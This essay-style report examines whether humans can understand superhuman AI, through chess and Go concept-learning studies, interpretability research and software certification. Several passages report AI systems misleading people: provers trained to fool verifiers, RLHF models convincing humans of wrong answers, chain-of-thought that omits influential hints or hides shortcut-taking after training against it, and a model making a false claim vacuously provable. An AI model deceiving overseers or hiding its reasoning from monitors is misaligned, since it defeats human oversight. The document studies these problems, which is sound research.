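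A very long proof may therefore become short once somebody has a new idea, and it is hard to know when to stop looking for one. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any sound formal system, there is a length beyond which the system can't prove any particular string to be incompressible. People will rarely be able to show that a very long explanation is the shortest. The Riemann proof shrank more than 200-fold in five days. The proof of the four-colour theorem has been harder to shorten. Twenty-one years after Appel and Haken's proof, Neil Robertson and colleagues published a simpler one, but it still had 633 configurations and needed a computer.

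### Concepts that a human mind could not form

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for a deeper limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is *cognitively closed* to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think that people can grasp everything. His example was consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people can't form a concept of that property because neither examining their own experience nor studying brains would reveal it.

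The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. He reasons that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. If a superhuman mind's thinking is computation, people could carry it out too, using machines to make up for their lack of speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that placing part of nature beyond all human explanation is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

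But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language. A person who did a neural network's calculations by hand would be in a similar position. Deutsch could answer that people can also create explanations of their own, and that nobody has found a limit to this ability. That is true, but people would have trouble recognising such a limit if they reached it, since a problem they can never solve looks much like one they haven't solved yet. And even if Deutsch is right in principle, an explanation that takes ten thousand years to learn wouldn't help anyone alive today.

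Researchers may never settle this disagreement by observation, but they can take a particular concept that a superhuman system has and people lack, and test whether anyone can learn it.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless contains many human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for concepts that people didn't have.

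AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of internal numbers, and a search then compares possible continuations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction *v* in the space of those numbers, so that a position can have more or less of it. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others it had considered and rejected, and solved this problem:

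minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the internal numbers at step *t* of the preferred and rejected continuations. The condition requires the preferred continuation to have at least as much of the concept at every step. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the total size of the entries in *v*, pushes most of them to zero, which leaves out whatever is irrelevant. For concepts to avoid, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

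The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because a concept that separates the two is likely to be one that AlphaZero learned late. They then tested whether each concept was teachable by taking an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves, training it on positions that illustrated the concept, and testing it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't account for these concepts any better than human games did.

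Four of the world's best players then tried to learn the remaining concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player got three or four concepts and worked through three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first solved the puzzles unaided. Then they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles that used the same concepts.

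All four improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after. Out of 12 puzzles, one went from 0 to 5 correct, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth solved 6 of 16 before and 7 of 15 after. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if Black hasn't moved that pawn. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". On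 the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

The results are encouraging, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without a lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to expect strange moves, though they think this is less likely with players who constantly search for unusual ideas. The scoring may also have hidden some learning, because only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, and players often mentioned that move in their notes before rejecting it.

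It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. They got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves and could explain individual ones, but the researchers struggled to put the concepts into words or say exactly what the example positions had in common. The study used only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, so it can't show how many of AlphaZero's other ideas people could learn.

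### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides more evidence, because a whole profession has been learning from superhuman programs. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, helped by a move that astonished the commentators. Similar programs soon became available to everyone.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. To measure the quality of each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Move quality had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

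Some of this may be memorisation. A superhuman program both taught the players and judged their play, so a player who copied its openings would score well without knowing why they work. A separate study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the largest improvement early in the game, where copying is easiest. A program may also have suggested the moves that are new to human players.

People can sometimes understand a weakness that a superhuman program misses. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it revealed that KataGo often failed to detect a slow encirclement of its stones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. Pelrine couldn't have matched the program's general skill, but he could explain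 what was wrong with its play.

### Teachers that adapt to the learner

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's analysis couldn't ask it why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try out moves and see its replies. Language models can do much more, because they can hold a conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim (a co-author of the AlphaZero study) and colleagues propose that a model should teach people about itself by talking with them. It would keep track of what each person already understands, choose examples to match, and correct misunderstandings. People might learn superhuman concepts this way that they would never find by examining the model's internals.

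Kim and colleagues admit that such teaching would be hard to evaluate, because every learner's questions change the lesson. It also depends on a cooperative model, and they consider it less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. Whether a model's account of itself is faithful is a separate question.

The 2026 trials of AI tutors had mixed results. Students got higher maths scores in Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone but lower grades in a US university trial by Liu and colleagues. All of the trials taught material that people already understood.

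Developers can also train a model to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct ones from wrong ones. The prover sometimes has a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and sometimes a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and repeat the process.

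As the verifier gets harder to fool, the helpful prover has to write solutions whose steps a weaker reader can check. Human checkers with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although the training never involved people.

A prover that must satisfy a weak verifier gets fewer problems right than one trained only for correct answers. Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the use. A bank might accept slightly worse decisions in return for reasons its staff can check, but a patient with a rare cancer might not. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, and there are few of those at the frontier of research.

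### Good simplifications and persuasive false ones

In the same experiment, however, people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. A model that learns what convinces a checker can use that knowledge to explain the truth or to hide a mistake, and the reader may feel equally well informed either way.

Ordinary training can have this effect even if nobody wants a deceptive model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training models on human approval made their answers more convincing but no more correct. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems.

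Mathematicians saw something similar in early 2026, when a group called First Proof tested AI on ten small unpublished theorems. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved perhaps eight, but also wrote thousands of pages of rubbish. Some false proofs overstated the published theorems they cited, and others had a crucial error buried in a tedious calculation. Proof checkers such as Lean can now catch these errors, but not a false plain-English explanation of a correct proof.

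Explanations can make people's judgment worse even when nothing in them is false. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI system's advice. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In another 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat. The researchers suspect these people had too much information to deal with.

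Asking people whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is good. It is better to test what they can do with it, as Schut and colleagues did by giving the grandmasters new puzzles. A tougher test would include cases where the AI is wrong, since people who understand its reasoning ought to reject its wrong answers more often, not just accept more of all its answers.

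Another safeguard is to have a second model argue against the explanation. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story, with a human judge who couldn't read the story. Judges who followed the debates picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the questions. A false explanation is harder to defend when an opponent is looking for the flaw. But these debaters could quote the story, and software verified their quotations. A debate about a superhuman idea might be much harder to judge if both sides used concepts the judge had never learned.

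A simplification is also safer if people can check parts of it separately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Bartosz Naskręcki's map of the proof, opens with a three-sentence summary. According to the summary, all the difficulty lies in one estimate about prime numbers, and the hypothesis follows from that estimate by well-understood steps. Proof checkers have confirmed that the hypothesis does follow if the estimate is assumed. A reader can therefore be sure that the summary divides the argument correctly before understanding the estimate.

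### Interpreting superhuman science

If people keep up with superhuman science, they may do so by studying its results rather than producing their own. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined this in a one-page story in *Nature* in 2000, written as an editorial from a journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. In the story, genetically altered "metahumans" do all the research and share it directly from brain to brain. Human journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant readers.

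Some human scientists have left the field, and others have turned to *hermeneutics*, or interpretation. They decipher metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and monitor metahuman laboratories from a distance. Critics in the story compare them to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were already available. The editor answers that interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and that people may spot uses that metahumans overlook. His example is a therapy that could gradually raise an ordinary mind to the metahuman level. Metahumans might never consider exploring it because they don't need it.

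The human scientists in Chiang's story have no teacher. They test their interpretations of metahuman work by experiment, and have recently confirmed their interpretation of some genetics papers that were ten years old. Real scientists can ask an AI system to explain its results and then test the explanation, which should be faster. But Chiang's metahumans understood their own work, whereas an AI system might find a result without having an explanation for it.

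Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more cheerful about such a future. Howlett describes an essay in which Litt imagines a library, written by superintelligent AI, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians could never prove anything new there, but Litt thinks they would be thrilled and get straight to work, because their job is already to understand things. They could rely on the library's proofs, whereas scientists in other fields would also have to work out which of the machines' results are true.

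Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 477* (2026) that AI is starting to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. If the trend continues, interpreting what machines find could become its own field, *machine hermeneutics*, whose specialists would explain the findings and test one another's explanations. The grandmasters needed about twelve puzzles to study a single chess concept, and they still learned only some of the concepts. At that rate, the field could spend years on ideas that a machine produced in a week, so it would have to choose which ones to study.

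## Can interpretability tools keep AI-run systems understandable?

Interpretability researchers examine a model to find out why it acts as it does, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero learned from its moves. If researchers could do this reliably for any model, a bank, court or regulator could check an AI system's reasons instead of taking them on trust. Some widely used tools are designed only to estimate which parts of the input mattered.

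### Which inputs mattered

*Feature attribution* is a post-hoc method that scores each part of an input by how much it affected the output. One popular tool, LIME, hides parts of the input at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

Demichelis mentions LIME's best-known example, an image classifier that confused wolves with snow because all the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, deliberately built this bad classifier and showed its predictions to 27 students. Ten of the students trusted it at first, but only three did after the group saw which patches of the photos LIME highlighted.

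Another tool, SHAP, uses a method from game theory to divide a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points to an applicant's risk score for a low income alone, 20 for a certain postcode alone, and 50 for both. SHAP averages the points each fact adds over the two possible orders of adding them. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 20. The postcode adds 20 or 40, so it gets 30. These scores total 50, but they don't show that 20 of the points arise only when both facts are present.

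Attribution can also look convincing when it is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This ruined the network's predictions, so a faithful map should have changed too. Some methods passed the test, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the higher layers became random. These maps resembled the output of a program that only traces the edges of objects, and a person looking at a neatly outlined bird could easily believe that the network had recognised it.

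### Features inside the network

An attribution score can accurately show which parts of an input affected a network's output, but not how the network used them. To learn that, researchers need to know what the network's internal numbers represent. They first tried interpreting individual neurons, but Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were the wrong unit to study because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons.

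A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns a list of neuron activities, *x*, into a much longer list of features, *f*, and then uses *f* to produce a reconstruction of the original list, *x̂*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each input therefore activates only a few features, and people can often name what the inputs that activate a given feature have in common. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* describes how the company then set this feature to an artificially high level and let the public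 talk to the altered model, which kept bringing up the bridge.

The features leave a lot out. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its internal numbers instead of the originals. GPT-4 then performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Tracing a computation

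An *attribution graph* shows how a model's features lead to one another and finally to an answer. Anthropic (2025) described a method that identifies features and then traces the circuits through which they interact. The researchers replace part of the model with a more readable substitute and draw an arrow wherever one active feature strengthens or weakens another.

For example, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of Claude's internal features led from Dallas to features for Texas, and from those to "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible graph alone, because it shows that Claude's answer depended on the Texas step.

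In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured just part of the computation. When run on its own, the readable substitute predicted the same next word as the original model about half the time.

The work was also slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At two hours each, a million such prompts would take a thousand people a year.

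### Neurons after all

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and methods, and Cammarata warns that the new one depends on what counts as one job.

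On this account, the apparently unrelated things a neuron responds to are often connected by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in November by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

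Even if each neuron is readable, a model may use too many of them for a person to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in another Qwen model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each *token* (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At one neuron label per second, a person would need 79 hours to read the labels for one token in the largest model.

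All of these studies used open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the findings should carry over to the labs' closed models, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on them.

### The model's own account

The easiest explanation to read is the one a model writes itself. Before they answer, reasoning models work through the problem in ordinary language, producing a *chain of thought*. On hard problems they need this text to reach the answer, but it may still leave out what influenced the answer most.

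Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

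A model asked afterwards how it got its answer can give an incorrect explanation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude added 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When they asked Claude to explain, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from human text, separately from learning to add. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude can describe only a small set of its internal representations, and that a much larger share of its processing is automatic.

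Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

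In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It was a small run that didn't feed into any released model. Anthropic has had similar accidents, and the essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could inherit the distorted reasoning if developers train them on it.

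A well-meaning company could easily repeat this mistake. If it rewarded its loan model for explanations that never mention postcodes, the model might stop mentioning them but still use them in its decisions.

### Can the research catch up?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He thought researchers might be five to ten years from something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reveal a model's flaws before anyone used the model. He also thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and described interpretability as in a race with it. He wanted more researchers to join the field and governments to use export controls on chips to gain time. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027.

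In one exercise that supports Amodei's optimism, a team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The 2026 work on neurons also supports his optimism, since it suggests that the basic parts of a network are easier to read than most researchers believed. But finding a planted flaw is much easier than reliably finding most of the flaws in a new model, when nobody knows how many there are.

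Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become less ambitious. In early 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal numbers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead choose specific safety problems, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and try the simplest method first.

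Anthropic's work on neurons gives this approach some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

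The practical approach may well make AI safer sooner. But it would do less to close the comprehension gap, because a classifier can flag a request without anyone understanding how the model would have handled it.

### Simple from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should use models they can understand directly where they can. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. If an explanation matches a model's decisions 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell that the explanation is wrong.

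Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Loomis case. A program that searches for short lists of rules found one that predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check it in a minute and argue that it was unfair to young men.

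Rudin also gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. When data are noisy, many different models usually fit them about equally well, and at least one of these is likely to be simple. The argument is persuasive for records such as age, income and previous offences, where each input is meaningful on its own, but much weaker for language and images. Nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a contract or write software, so following Rudin's advice would mean not using AI for those jobs, or at least for the high-stakes ones.

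Developers might instead redesign large networks to be more readable. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* summarises an early attempt, in which changing one mathematical function raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60% without hurting performance. The change may have made some features harder to find. Cammarata later retrained an old image network with a more modern design and could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, compared with almost none in the original. Both results concern single neurons, so neither network became as easy to check as Rudin's list.

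### Are the concepts real?

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, accuse interpretability researchers of *reification*, or treating an abstraction as a real thing. They compare the field to early research on intelligence. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis to reduce many test scores to a single number, then concluded that this number measured a real thing in the mind, intelligence. But the method will produce such a number from almost any data. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. They add that researchers at different labs don't agree on what a model's internal representations are or how to find them.

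This is a fair warning about sparse autoencoders, whose training rewards them for producing a tidy list of features whether or not the network works that way. Méloux and colleagues showed the danger when they got plausible explanations from random networks. Cammarata's essay also supports the charge of disagreement, because in it Cammarata rejects an interpretation of a circuit that he had published with Chris Olah, now at Anthropic.

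Interpretability researchers can reply that they do more than summarise correlations, because they can change a model and see what happens. Spearman couldn't raise one person's general intelligence and see whether their test scores rose. Anthropic's researchers could replace a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". Shone and Dunlap tested their claims by switching neurons off.

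Switching off a neuron can show that a model needs it for a certain answer, but the label people have given the neuron may still be wrong or too narrow. For example, an automated description of the "John" neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. Researchers can better test a label by using it to predict what the model will do in cases they didn't use to choose the label.

### From one model to a society

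If interpretability succeeded completely, anyone could get a faithful, readable account of why a model gave a particular answer. They could find out whether a loan model used postcodes, or whether a medical model had learned something about a disease or only about the hospital's scanner. But they would still have to test the model's predictions to find out whether it was right about the world, as Stokes's team did with halicin.

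A bank might use one model to read payslips, another to estimate risk and a third to write to applicants. If the payslip model reports income after tax but the risk model was trained on income before tax, the bank will refuse people it should accept. Explaining either model alone would not reveal this mismatch, so staff would have to compare the two. They would also need to know who set the score at which the bank refuses a loan, and why. If a manager chose it to meet a sales target, examining the models would not show that.

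Connecting many banks creates effects that no single bank's staff can see. Several banks' models might independently judge lending in one district to be slightly risky. If they all lend less there, house prices fall, more borrowers struggle to repay, and the models' predictions come true. Each bank could fully explain its own decisions without knowing that the banks had together caused the decline. The simulated pricing programs had the same problem on a small scale.

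Interpretability can explain only part of what citizens want to know about a government's decisions. If ministers cut a benefit on a model's advice, interpretability could show which forecasts the advice depended on, but not whether saving money should matter more than preventing hardship, or why parliament agreed to the cut. Citizens need reasons from the people who made those choices, and some way to remove those people from office.

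Understanding individual models would still help with these larger systems. If a hundred banks use the same model, researchers who find a flaw in it can warn all of them. Better explanations of how each model works would also make simulations of a market more realistic. But somebody would have to collect those explanations from competing companies, keep them up to date as the models changed, and study what happens when the models interact.

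### AI that interprets AI

People can't study and describe a model's neurons by hand. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron or was random text. That is a fairly easy test, because even a description as vague as "something to do with ships" would usually be enough to pick out a passage about the *Titanic* from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based on the description. The simulation undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

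Anyone who relies on AI-written descriptions of neurons has to trust the model that wrote them, the model that judged them and the companies that trained both. If both models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the judge will approve wrong descriptions. Users of the proof assistant Lean have less to take on trust, because every proof is checked by a small kernel that people can read and rewrite independently. Interpretability has no equivalent check, because no fixed rules determine whether "ships" is the right description of a neuron.

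People can check a random sample of the neuron descriptions. If they tested 100 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the descriptions were wrong. In a network with a million neurons, that could still mean almost 30,000 wrong descriptions, and the sample would probably miss a single dangerous neuron.

A better check is to repeat Anthropic's exercise with AI systems as the investigators. Researchers would hide flaws in some models, leave others alone, and count how many flaws each AI interpreter found and how many it reported that weren't there. They could use interpreters from rival companies, which would be less likely to make the same mistakes. The test would give people a measured error rate for an interpreter they can't follow step by step, at least for the kinds of flaws that researchers know how to plant.

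## Can regulators and auditors certify what they do not understand?

Researchers can measure how often an AI interpreter finds planted flaws, but someone has to decide whether that is often enough for a hospital or an airliner. Regulators usually decide for the public, who can't test a pacemaker or an autopilot themselves. Regulators' usual methods assume that the engineers who built a system can say what each part is for.

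### Tracing every line

Companies that write airliner software normally follow a standard called DO-178C. Suppose a system must sound a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Engineers split this requirement into more detailed ones, then link each to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

Each piece of code must also trace back to a requirement. If a reviewer finds code that doesn't, the company has to remove or justify it, because it might do something nobody intended. In the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The landing-gear warning has two conditions, so it needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. A decision with ten conditions may need tests for only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Such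 a small number can be enough partly because engineers can read the code and see what else might affect the decision.

Most of these steps fail for a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a runway, so the developers supply thousands of labelled photographs instead of detailed requirements. No line of code or weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Processing one photograph runs nearly every line, so tests can cover all the code and still show little about how the network will handle the next photograph. Reviewers also can't read through the weights to find behaviour that no requirement calls for. They can still trace the ordinary software around the network, including the code that determines how the aircraft uses the network's output.

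### Three billion hours

A regulator could ignore the inside of the network and count its failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A network that reads 3,000 scans without a mistake therefore probably makes fewer than one mistake per thousand scans. A hospital could collect that evidence in weeks.

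Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing that software meets this standard would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A new version of the software would need a new test, unless somebody could show that the change didn't matter.

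In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not show that ordinary software met the very low failure rates required of life-critical systems. Certification under DO-178C relies on engineers being able to explain and check the code, rather than on measuring those rates, so losing that ability with a neural network is a serious problem.

Combining two networks is a shortcut to high reliability only if they fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will then fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But in a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran a million tests. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict, because different people found the same cases difficult. Networks trained on similar photographs may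 well share blind spots too.

Engineers can instead put a simple, traditionally certified program around the network. The network might generate a path to the runway, and the program would reject any path that left a safe corridor. This works well when people can define what is safe without the network's help, but it doesn't help if the network has to locate the runway.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

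A formal proof can cover every input at once, so it doesn't depend on how many inputs are tested. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem to prove properties of open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. It started from *fuzz tests*, which run part of a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes.

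Claude turned 239 of these tests, from 123 libraries, into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the compiled test program will finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them.

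This is a large advance, since attackers often exploit memory errors. Experts had needed years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines. But the guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the tests reach. It also assumes a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could prove anything, so those proofs don't protect anyone still using the unfixed code.

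A program can finish without crashing and still do the wrong thing, as when payroll software sends a salary to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the statement it proves is the one intended. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that AI-written proofs can be trusted because the checker will reject any nonsense and the model can try again. However, the model may also have written the statement being proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false claim into a formal statement. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 45. The system added the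 condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so the theorem applies to nothing, and a checker will accept a proof of it.

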